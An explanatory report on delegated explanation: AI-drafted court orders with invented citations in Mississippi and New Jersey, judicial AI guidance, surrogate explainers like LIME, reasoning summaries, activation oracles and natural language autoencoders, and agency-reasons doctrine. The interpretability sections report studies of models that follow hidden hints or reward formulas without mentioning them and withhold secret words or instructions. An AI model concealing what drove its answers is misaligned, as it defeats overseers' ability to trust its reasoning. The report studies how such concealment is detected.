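The state appealed the injunction to the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. Ten days before the hearing, the court told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over the case.

At the hearing on August 31, 2026, Judge Jerry Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether this was a "pretty serious matter". McDuff agreed, but replied that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). According to the Star Herald, he also argued that the errors should not count because Wingate had made his decision before anyone wrote the AI draft. One of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's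 *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

McDuff's answer is the usual defence of clerks, that the judge decides and someone else only explains. But nobody outside the chambers could check that the decision came first, and Wingate did not describe the sequence of events in his letter. The defence also fits the July order better than the August injunction. By August the July order was part of the case, and Wingate had already defended it. If the draft had given him a false impression of the law's contents or of what universities had done, that impression could have influenced the August ruling, even if he had made up his mind in July without the draft.

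If McDuff was right that an invented case played no part in the decision, it did not affect the result. But the published reasons were then a poor guide to the real ones, which was another difficulty for his clients because the state could challenge only the reasons it had been given.

On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction in case No. 25-60496 and told the chief judge of Wingate's district to assign the case to someone else. Smith's opinion described the proceedings as "a botch job, to say the least," according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* also quotes the phrase "sloppy edicts" from the opinion. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined the opinion, while Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with its last paragraph, which contained the orders to vacate and reassign.

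Robinson reports that the majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, and an appeals court can vacate an injunction for that reason no matter who drafted it. The ruling therefore does not establish that an injunction fails because AI helped write an earlier order. The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 was constitutional, but it spent about ten pages telling the next judge how to read the law and which legal rules to apply. Meanwhile, the state can enforce the law again, although the plaintiffs had no part in the errors.

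The inventions probably mattered more to the decision to reassign the case, which the Fifth Circuit rarely does. The court has two tests for reassignment. Under the first, it considers whether the judge would find it hard to put aside views already expressed, whether a new judge would protect the appearance of justice, and how much work the change would duplicate. Under the second, it considers whether a reasonable observer might doubt the judge's impartiality. Arrington reports that the panel found the case met both tests.

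Neither test depends on who wrote the order. The court removed the judge even though the clerk and the software had produced the false material. Smith wrote sarcastically that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had ignored and manipulated the governing law, apparently to satisfy a policy agenda. The panel could not tell from the text whether it was criticising Wingate's reasoning or a program's, but it held him responsible either way.

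The Supreme Court of Canada was more lenient with the judge who copied 321 paragraphs, but the defendants in that case had been able to answer the copied arguments. Nobody could have responded in advance to material that Perplexity made up.

The Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction on Wingate. Eight months earlier it had fined a lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500 for using AI to draft much or all of a brief without checking it, and for not being forthcoming when the court asked her about it (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 2026). Courts have direct power over the lawyers who appear before them but much less over a judge with life tenure. Christina Frohock, a law professor, predicted in July 2025 that nobody would learn what had happened in Wingate's chambers unless an appeals court demanded to know. A senator asked first, and the appeals court relied on the explanation Wingate gave him.

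### The intern in New Jersey

On the day Wingate withdrew his order, Judge Julien Neals of the federal trial court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in an unrelated case. In it, he had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations from them, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. The company's lawyers had written to Neals about the errors.

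Neals also answered a letter from Grassley, explaining that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. This broke the rules of both his chambers and the law school. As in Mississippi, the draft had gone out before the normal checks.

The two judges took different steps to prevent a repeat. Neals already prohibited generative AI in research and drafting but had told his staff only in person, so he put the ban in writing. Wingate did not mention a ban, but he required a second law clerk to review every draft before it reached him, and had staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft.

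Wingate's method looks more likely than Neals's to catch an invented case, because it requires printouts of the cited cases and nobody can print a case that does not exist. Neals's intern had broken an existing rule, and putting that rule in writing won't stop someone who intends to hide what they are doing. Wingate's second clerk would also catch errors unrelated to AI. But a real case may not support the point it is cited for, and the printouts help with that only if someone reads them. Neither judge promised to spend more time on the drafts himself.

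### What the guidance asks of judges

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's first order. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which runs the courts' administration, described it in a letter to Grassley. The guidance

- cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases,
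- advises extreme caution when using AI on new legal questions,
- recommends that users independently check everything AI produces, and
- reminds judges and staff that they are accountable for work done with its help.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts calls these recommendations temporary guideposts. The guidance encourages individual courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools. It also leaves disclosure to the people using AI, who should consider whether to tell anyone, and whom.

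According to the letter, deciding a case is a core judicial function, but it is less clear whether writing the reasons is one too. This distinction follows the traditional division of work between judge and clerk and has the same weakness, because the person who writes the reasons often chooses the legal ground. The duty to check is also narrow, since a clerk can verify that every case exists and every quotation is accurate without asking whether the judge agrees with the argument.

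England and Wales take a similar approach in judicial guidance first published in December 2023 and revised since. Judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. The guidance allows AI for tasks such as summarising long documents, but advises against relying on it for legal research or analysis. Judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so a judge who follows the guidance may use AI without telling the parties.

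In a 2025 tax case, *Evans v HMRC*, the English tribunal judge Christopher McNall explained that he had used AI to summarise the papers in a dispute over the disclosure of documents. He said he had checked the summaries, treated them only as a first draft, and not used AI for legal research. He added that the decision carried his name and that he was responsible for it. The losing party still had to take his word that he had checked the summaries, but knew enough to ask about his use of AI on appeal.

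When chambers don't disclose that they used AI, parties have little evidence of it. Before Wingate's admission, Ben Cooper, a University of Mississippi law professor who studies AI, told Vance and Bose that realistic-sounding fabrications are the "hallmark" of AI use in chambers, but that he couldn't prove AI had been used. If the draft had contained no fabrications, nobody would have had reason to ask.

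### How many judges use it

A team led by Northwestern University researchers surveyed a random sample of about 500 federal judges and published the results in 2026. Of the 112 who answered, roughly 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only about a fifth used one weekly or daily. A UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors and other legal professionals in 96 countries, published in 2024, found that 44% had used AI tools for work and only 9% had received training or guidelines from their organisations.

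These figures are rough. Most of the judges the Northwestern group approached did not reply, and those who did may be more interested in AI than the rest. "Use" also ranges from searching a legal database that has an AI feature to having a chatbot draft an opinion. Wingate noted that his chambers' ordinary citation checker contained AI, so some judges may be using AI without thinking of it as AI.

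A survey of judges may also miss AI drafting that the judges don't know about. Neals would truthfully have answered that his chambers did not allow generative AI, while his intern was using ChatGPT. An anonymous survey of clerks and interns would give a better estimate of how often AI contributes to opinions and how often the judge knows.

### Is an AI drafter just another clerk?

The law professor Eugene Volokh argued for AI in judging in "Chief Justice Robots" (2019), three years before ChatGPT appeared. He asked readers to imagine software that regularly beats human lawyers in brief-writing competitions. Courts could then use it as a staff attorney, drafting opinions for judges to approve. If its opinions also regularly beat those of human judges in a contest judged by experienced lawyers, Volokh thought society should in principle accept it as a judge, provided that its makers could protect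 it from hacking.

Volokh would judge the opinion a losing party receives by whether its reasons persuade competent readers. If they do, it does not matter whether a human mind produced them. Martin Golding made much the same argument about human judges. On this view, the reasons don't need to belong to anyone, so most of the debate about whether the judge adopted them becomes irrelevant.

The Mississippi order shows a practical problem with the test. An invented case that supports the argument perfectly makes an opinion more persuasive to readers who don't look it up. Volokh's expert readers would therefore also have to check the sources and compare the opinion with the record. That is manageable in a contest but harder in daily work, where the main appeal of an AI draft is that it saves time.

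Other critics object to the aim itself. In "Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice" (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argued that AI would push courts towards standardised decisions and away from mercy and discretion in individual cases. They also worried that the public would stop taking part in a legal system that few people understood. A persuasion contest would not reveal either change, because each opinion could be excellent on its own.

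Andrew Coan and Harry Surden tested chatbots on constitutional questions in "Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation" (2025). They argued that AI cannot remove the need for value judgments in such cases, only move them somewhere less visible, such as the wording of the question. The chatbots' answers depended on the method of interpretation they were told to use and tended to reverse when the chatbots were given standard counterarguments. More recent models may be steadier, but the results suggest a risk for judges who ask AI for an opinion supporting a decision they have already made. Judges value discovering that a result "won't write", meaning that they cannot justify it in an opinion, and they may never discover this if AI can draft an opinion for either side on request.

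Richard Posner complained that clerks have this fault too, and another experiment suggests that AI may be more like clerks than judges. In "Judge AI" (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor and Richard Posner's son, and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a fictional war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already tested on federal judges. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and in which side precedent favoured. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o and law students did the opposite.

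This was one case and one model, which is now old. If the pattern is general, a judge might rule for a defendant out of sympathy, and an AI drafter would then explain the ruling with precedents that had not influenced the judge. A clerk just out of law school might well do the same, in which case AI drafting would not widen the gap between the judge's reasons and those given in the opinion.

Invented sources are not unique to AI either, as Newton's order illustrates. Clerks and AI differ more clearly in what happens after a mistake. A clerk can explain where an argument came from and why another was left out, and has a reputation to lose. When Wingate had to respond, he could discipline the clerk but not Perplexity. If many chambers rely on the same few models, they can also share blind spots, whereas a clerk's odd view of the law influences only one judge at a time.

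The more important difference may be that AI can take over the clerk's part in the reasoning. When a judge signs a clerk's draft after a glance, the clerk has normally at least worked through the argument and come to believe it. Suppose the judge in the roof case tells the clerk to dismiss the owner's claim. The clerk passes the instruction to an AI tool, which finds the contract clause and builds the opinion around it. The clerk confirms that every citation is real, a second clerk attaches the printouts, and the judge signs. The opinion may be correct, but nobody in chambers has considered whether the clause covers a leak that the owner could not have seen.

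## AI explanations produced by a separate system

In the Mississippi case, a judge made the decision and AI helped write the reasons. When a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, one program can decide who gets a loan and another can explain why.

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues recommended that regulators treat the program that explains a decision as separate from the program that makes it. The group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, who met at Harvard, began with what the law asks people to explain. A court that looks into a refused loan usually wants to know which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the result, or why two similar applicants got different answers. It is not interested in how signals travelled through the loan officer's brain.

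An outsider can often answer these questions without seeing inside the model, by changing the inputs and watching the output. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, for example, a tester can resubmit the application with only the race changed. The company can therefore explain its decisions without revealing trade secrets. Testers can also measure how often the explaining program is right and identify the cases where it is wrong. A regulator could then demand explanations for certain kinds of decisions, or for a certain share of them, and let the deciding model use more complicated logic elsewhere. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought that companies might come to specialise in explanation.

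A separate program can explain a model's decisions by producing a rule that a person can understand and that makes its own prediction about each application. Under a fairly strict standard, the explanation is faithful only if the rule's prediction matches the model's decision on both the original application and slightly altered versions of it. A rule can easily match the decision on the original application but fail to match on the altered versions.

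### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method for building surrogates, which is designed to explain any classifier's predictions one at a time.

To explain a refused loan, LIME generates many variants of the application, perhaps with a higher income or a shorter job history, and runs the bank's model on each to get a score. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, counting the variants closest to the original most heavily. The output is a short list of factors, such as "low income" or "two missed payments", with a weight for each.

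In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the bank's model, π gives more weight to variants near the original application, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of factors in the formula. L measures how badly g imitates f:

L = sum over the variants of π × (f's score − g's score)²

Suppose the bank's model scores a variant 0.8 and the simple formula scores it 0.7. If the variant is close to the original and has a weight of 0.9, the gap adds 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 to L. If it is distant and has a weight of 0.1, the same gap adds only 0.001.

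The first term favors formulas that closely match the model's scores, and the second favors short ones. Neither depends on how the bank's model reached its scores, so two models that produced the same scores in different ways would get the same explanation. The formula also depends on which variants the program happened to generate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that fitting a LIME explanation involves several kinds of uncertainty that users tend to overlook.

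### When agreement hides a false reason

A common way to grade a surrogate is by its fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate and the decider agree:

fidelity = cases in which they agree ÷ all cases

Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone who lives in certain postcodes and ignores income. Its engineers fit a surrogate to 1,000 past decisions, and the best simple rule they find is that the model refuses people with low incomes. Most people in the listed postcodes do have low incomes, so the rule works well:

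| | Low income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a listed postcode | 380 | 25 |
| Lives elsewhere | 25 | 570 |

The model and the surrogate both refuse the 380 applicants in the top left and both accept the 570 in the bottom right. They agree on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so the fidelity is 95%. Yet the bank would tell all 380 that it refused them because of their incomes, when income played no part in any of those decisions.

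The engineers can find the mistake by experiment. If they raise the incomes of those 380 applicants and leave the postcodes alone, the surrogate predicts that the model will accept them all, but the model still rejects them all. If the engineers change only the postcodes, the model accepts everyone.

This surrogate would fail the standard that Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed, because its predictions go wrong when someone changes an application. LIME would probably do better than a surrogate fitted only to past applicants, since it can vary income and postcode separately. But some of the variants may describe people who are very rare among real applicants, and the model's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants. A dishonest lender could even build a model that detected artificial applications and treated only those fairly.

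LIME's explanations are also limited to the factors it is given. If the list of possible reasons leaves out postcode, the surrogate will use the closest factor on the list. Doshi-Velez and colleagues raised a related problem about characteristics such as race and age, which a model can often reconstruct from other data. A tester can't look for stand-ins for age in a dataset that doesn't record age. They concluded that the law must let companies collect sensitive information for testing and forbid them to use it for anything else.

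Low income is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan, just as the late notice was an acceptable reason to rule for the tenant. Later tenants could rely on the late notice, but nothing makes the bank's model follow the surrogate's rule. An applicant who believes the letter, finds a better-paid job and applies again from the same address will get another refusal.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

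Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The main providers hide this text and use a program to summarize it in a few readable paragraphs for users.

Anthropic is the most explicit about who writes the summary. According to *Thinking*, a page of its current developer documentation, a different model from the one the developer is using writes it, and "The thinking model does not receive the summarized output." No setting returns the raw reasoning, and on the newest models developers get a summary only if they ask for one. Developers can send the full reasoning back for the reasoning model to use later in the conversation, but only in an encrypted form that they can't read.

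OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning and supplies summaries on request. Its developer guide mentions a "summarizer" whose settings vary between models, but doesn't identify the model it uses. Google describes its summaries as condensed versions of the model's "raw thoughts". One sentence in its guide suggests, but doesn't state, that the reasoning model writes them itself.

A summariser has much better material than a surrogate because it works from the reasoning the model wrote out before answering. It resembles a clerk who has the judge's full notes but can't ask the judge about them. A summary can still mislead if it omits or distorts a step in the reasoning, or if the reasoning itself omits what drove the answer. The provider could check for the first problem by comparing the summary with the reasoning, but the user could not.

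Experiments with hints show how the second problem arises. When researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, models changed their answers to match it without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) bases one of its tests on this result. Even a perfectly accurate summary of such reasoning would leave out the hint.

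### Descriptions of a model's internal state

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. Researchers have recently trained other models to describe these numbers in words. These descriptions could reveal influences that never appear in the model's written reasoning.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer questions about another model's activations (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). An oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. The researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in a plain-English question, and the oracle replies in English. They trained it on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether the text that produced the activations was a positive review or which words came next.

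They then tested the oracles on models that withheld information. In one test, 20 models had learned to help a user guess a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, the model followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, against 52%. These are improvements, but an oracle that misses about four secret words in five is not yet reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, which may be present in the activations but missing from the answers.

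A newer method needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the English and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

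loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers reported success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that output h̄ regardless of the text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For three Claude models, the trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss does not require the English to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept it readable by first training the verbaliser on ordinary summaries of text and then penalising it for drifting from that style. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's account for general readers, reports that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve. But the verbaliser kept making false claims about the text at a substantial and roughly constant rate. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for instance,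 it named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more often true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings by other means.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful reconstruction shows only that the words identify the activation, not that they describe it correctly. A visitor told to look for the house with the blue door may find the right house even if its door is green, as long as no other house fits better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a very similar system that Slava Chalnev built independently. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7%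 of the time. Chalnev thought this mostly confirmed that the two halves of the system worked together, not that the descriptions were good. The loan surrogate's 95% figure is limited in the same way.

The verbaliser's descriptions contain information about the model's internal state, whatever else they get wrong, although sceptics also suspect that it merely guesses what text the model was reading and rewrites it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this suspicion with three altered versions of the same model, each of which had learned to hint at a different secret word. The verbaliser gave a different answer for each version, even though all three read identical text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used, among other material, English essays by writers with nine different native languages. Under almost every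 wording of the question, the model Qwen3-8B was better at inferring facts such as the writer's native language from the descriptions than from the essays themselves.

The most persuasive evidence comes from changing the model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The verbaliser's description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or a related rhyme about half the time.

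In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They took this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld caution that the adjustment carries the new message into the model, so the model may have responded as if told that even numbers earned a penalty. The experiment shows that this part of the model's state affects its choice, but "belief" may be the wrong word for it.

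### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Researchers have tested whether a language model, like a judge who writes her own opinions, can explain its decisions better than an outsider can.

Li and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how Qwen3-8B would behave in experiments. In the first task, the researchers ran Qwen on an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". Each trained model had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change, and to what. In the second task, it had to predict what would happen to Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question if someone removed a hint. The researchers knew the correct explanations because they had run the experiments. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were fully correct.

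| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Once trained to explain its answers, Qwen explained them better than Llama did. Without that training, Qwen rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, so being the decider gave it almost no advantage.

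Results on a third task suggest that the advantage comes from the explainer's similarity to the model it explains. The explainers had to describe what kinds of text set off particular patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. On activations from ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 when explaining itself, and Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 49.3. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger and more capable relative, scored only 33.8 even with help in translating between the two models' activations, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1.

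The researchers left the target model unchanged and trained a copy of it to explain it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Strictly speaking, none of these models explained itself, because the copy is a separate explainer, though one with the same training as the decider.

Later studies disagree about how general the advantage is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do next, even when the other explainers were stronger. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model whose behaviour had changed explained its new behaviour better than an external explainer did. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt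 would affect each of them, and each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other did.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour and checked whose behaviour the answers fitted best. The average of other models' answers predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a score of 0.35 against 0.24. Averaging helps somewhat because individual errors tend to cancel out, but even when compared individually, models' answers fitted their own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Much of what looked like self-knowledge was general knowledge about how language models behave.

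The type of question probably explains part of the disagreement. A copy of a model should have an advantage in reading that model's activations, because it already uses the same format. An outsider can learn about outward behaviour from the same examples as the model itself. But the type of question doesn't explain why Qwen did so much better than Llama on the hints, which involved no activations. Other researchers' results on hints are mixed.

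*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the earlier part of this dispute. Some researchers argue that a model predicts itself well only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. The paper concludes that models do have special access to their own learned concepts, but that these results don't show them observing their own processing. On either account, a close copy of the decider is a sensible choice of explainer.

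### Rudin's case for models that need no explainer

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against using a separate system to explain opaque models used for important decisions. She thinks such explanations encourage people to keep using opaque models, with possibly catastrophic results. She wants designers to build models that people can understand directly, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and image recognition.

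In the loan example, an interpretable model might be a short list of rules, or a table that assigns points for income and missed payments and grants a loan to anyone above a certain total. The table itself makes the decision, so nobody has to use a second program to guess at the reasons. If the designers had included a postcode rule, anyone who read the table would see it, whereas a surrogate might not show it. If a surrogate matched the bank's model on every possible application, the bank could discard the model and use the surrogate instead. Otherwise, the surrogate is wrong about some applications, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

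Simple models, however, may be less accurate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had worried a year earlier that a duty to explain could lead designers to reject good solutions that can't be reduced to factors a person can follow. Where lives are at stake, an opaque model with fewer errors may be the better choice, and society can check it through its overall record. They were still willing to accept a slightly less accurate loan model if people could verify that it didn't discriminate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, disputes that interpretability usually requires giving up accuracy. It says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and that it is unclear whether important decisions ever require an opaque one.

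Rudin's argument is strong for loans, where the data fit in a table and a designer can compare a points system with an opaque model on the same past applicants. If the two are about equally accurate, the bank has little excuse for using the opaque one. Her argument is harder to apply to a language model that reads a forty-page medical file, because nobody has a short list of rules that does the same job. This is why researchers keep working on activation explainers despite their faults. Even a points table that is easy to understand can contain an unfair rule, and the applicant still needs someone to challenge it.

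An interpretable model's explanation matches its decision more closely than any judge's can. The model's points table contains everything that determined the result, while even judges who write every word of their opinions may give reasons that didn't influence their decisions.

### How an explainer differs from a clerk

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare AI systems with human deciders, including judges and juries. They point out that people can explain a decision long after making it, but often inaccurately, while an AI system can rerun a decision exactly if its designers stored the right data. Šekrst and Geld compare the new descriptions of activations to testimony and to people's unreliable reports of their own thinking. They worry that a regulator might take an explainer's failure to report a problem as proof that there is none. The comparison with law clerks and the use of the four tests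 of adoption are original to this report.

A bank's model has no authority to make the reasons in a loan letter official. Any authority the letter has comes from the bank that sends it. The model also can't review the letter, because its only inputs are numbers about applicants. A language model could read the summary of its reasoning, but Anthropic's system doesn't show it the summary. A provider could do so and ask the model whether it agrees, but a "yes" would also need checking. A judge's approval of a clerk's draft has the same weakness to some degree, but judges are accountable for the opinions they sign.

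The model also has little control over the explanation. A judge can tell a clerk which ground to use before the drafting starts, while a surrogate's designers choose the possible reasons without input from the model. A reasoning summary comes closest to giving the model this control, because the model writes out its reasoning before the summariser begins, but it can't indicate to the summariser which step mattered most.

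A clerk who finds that a result "won't write", meaning that it can't be justified in a written opinion, can go back to the judge, but an explainer usually starts work after the decision is final and can't reopen it. The bank could add a similar check by holding back any refusal for which the surrogate predicts acceptance. In the loan example, this would catch the refusals of the 25 people with higher incomes in listed postcodes, and an employee puzzled by them might then discover the postcode rule. The check would not directly help the other 380 people, whose refusals all seem to make sense.

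AI explainers can do better than clerks at giving reasons that the decision depended on, because a tester can rerun a model thousands of times on altered facts and see whether its decision changes. A judge can't forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed, so one can only ask her whether she would have ruled differently without, for example, a contract clause.

Such tests can also deal with decisions that have two sufficient reasons. Suppose the bank's model refused anyone who had a low income or lived in a listed postcode. If an applicant had both, changing only her income or only her address would make no difference, so a careless tester might conclude that neither mattered. Changing both would lead to an acceptance, and testing each factor without the other would show that either was enough for a refusal.

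Access to the model's internals allows more direct experiments. Šekrst and Geld describe one in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The researchers could therefore test the explanation with a prediction that might have failed, without relying on how convincing it sounded. Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best standard available, but it takes a great deal of work for each question, which is why explainers that produce fluent English with less work are so attractive.

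If an experiment shows that a reason is false, the designers can change either the explanation or the model. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model to behave as its explanations describe, even if those explanations were initially inaccurate. The bank, for example, could retrain its model to decide by income and ignore postcode. That would give the surrogate's rule some of the force of a precedent, since the stated reason would govern later applicants. The 380 people who had already received a false explanation would still need new decisions.

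Applicants can't run these tests themselves, because each has only one income and one address, and the bank controls access to its model. Unlike a judge's reasons, the model's can be tested, but that helps an applicant only if the bank runs the tests or lets someone else do so.

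## Explanations written by an organisation's lawyers or staff

A loan refusal letter carries the bank's name, but an employee, a lawyer or an outside supplier may have written it. Government agencies explained their decisions through staff long before banks used models. American courts have a strict rule about which of an agency's explanations count, and credit law now has a very similar one.

### Reasons given at the time

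The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had to approve the reorganisation of a company that owned water, gas and electricity businesses. While the plans were before the SEC, C. T. Chenery and other managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, those shares would have become new stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC approved the plan only after an amendment made the managers give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest.

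The SEC accepted that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price. Its opinion relied on what it took to be an established court rule that people in such a position of trust may not trade in the company's shares. The Supreme Court found that the courts had no such rule for company managers. The SEC's lawyers made a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that the SEC's long experience of these deals justified a strict ban. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought the SEC might well have had the power to impose a ban for that reason. But the SEC had not given that reason in its opinion, and he held that courts must judge an order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based."

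Frankfurter also explained why an appeals court may uphold a lower court's correct result despite a wrong reason. If the lower court made a mistake of law, the appeals court can supply the right ground itself, and sending the case back would waste time. But whether managers should be free to trade was a policy question that Congress had given to the SEC, so the judges could not answer it for the agency. He compared it to a question of fact that only a jury can settle.

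Three of the seven justices who took part dissented. Hugo Black thought the SEC's reasons were clear enough, and complained that the Court was sending the case back so that the SEC could "use more words". As Black expected, the SEC "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court's 1947 decision upholding the second order.

The rule is not always a formality, because agencies sometimes change their decisions after a court sends a case back. A 1990 study of such cases by Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that the challengers went on to win major changes in about 40% of them. The courts had sent those cases back for many kinds of error, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of bad reasons.

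Under the rule, courts treat the reasons an agency issues with its decision as the agency's own, even if staff wrote them. Staff often draft an agency's opinion, sometimes after the commissioners have voted. By this standard, the late notice that the clerk found in the tenant's case would count as the judge's reason, because the judge published it in the opinion.

### Late reasons from lawyers and from a new secretary

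*Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962) concerned trucking companies that had refused, under pressure from a union, to handle certain freight. The Interstate Commerce Commission responded by licensing a new carrier. The existing companies argued that the Commission could instead have ordered them to handle the freight, and its decision barely addressed that argument. The Commission's lawyers told the Supreme Court that such an order would not have worked. The Court replied that the Commission had never found this, and that courts may not accept "appellate counsel's post hoc rationalizations for agency action", according to the text of the ruling on Leagle, a legal database.

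The lawyers may have been right about the order, but they were employed to win the appeal and would presumably have offered whatever argument looked best by then. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the ban in 1965 when it sent a case back to the National Labor Relations Board, which had not explained why it treated apparently similar workplaces differently.

Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, argued that the rule rests on more than distrust of agency lawyers. Courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never mentioned, so they have no general objection to finding a better reason afterwards. On Stack's account, agencies are different because Congress gives them power on the condition that they exercise their own judgment and state their grounds. If lawyers could supply the grounds later, people to whom Congress gave no power would be making the policy,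 and the officials who do have the power could avoid answering for it.

This explains well why a lawyer's reason should not count, but it does less to explain *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), in which the late reasons came from the head of the department. In September 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Her memorandum relied on the attorney general's view that the programme was unlawful. A court found that explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to improve it. In June 2018 a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memorandum, which stood by Duke's decision and added policy reasons.

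Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that the department could either explain Duke's original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons and go through the proper procedure again. Nielsen had chosen to defend the old decision, so the Court disregarded her new reasons. The Court then rejected Duke's memorandum because Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the programme's other benefits, or how far people had come to rely on the programme.

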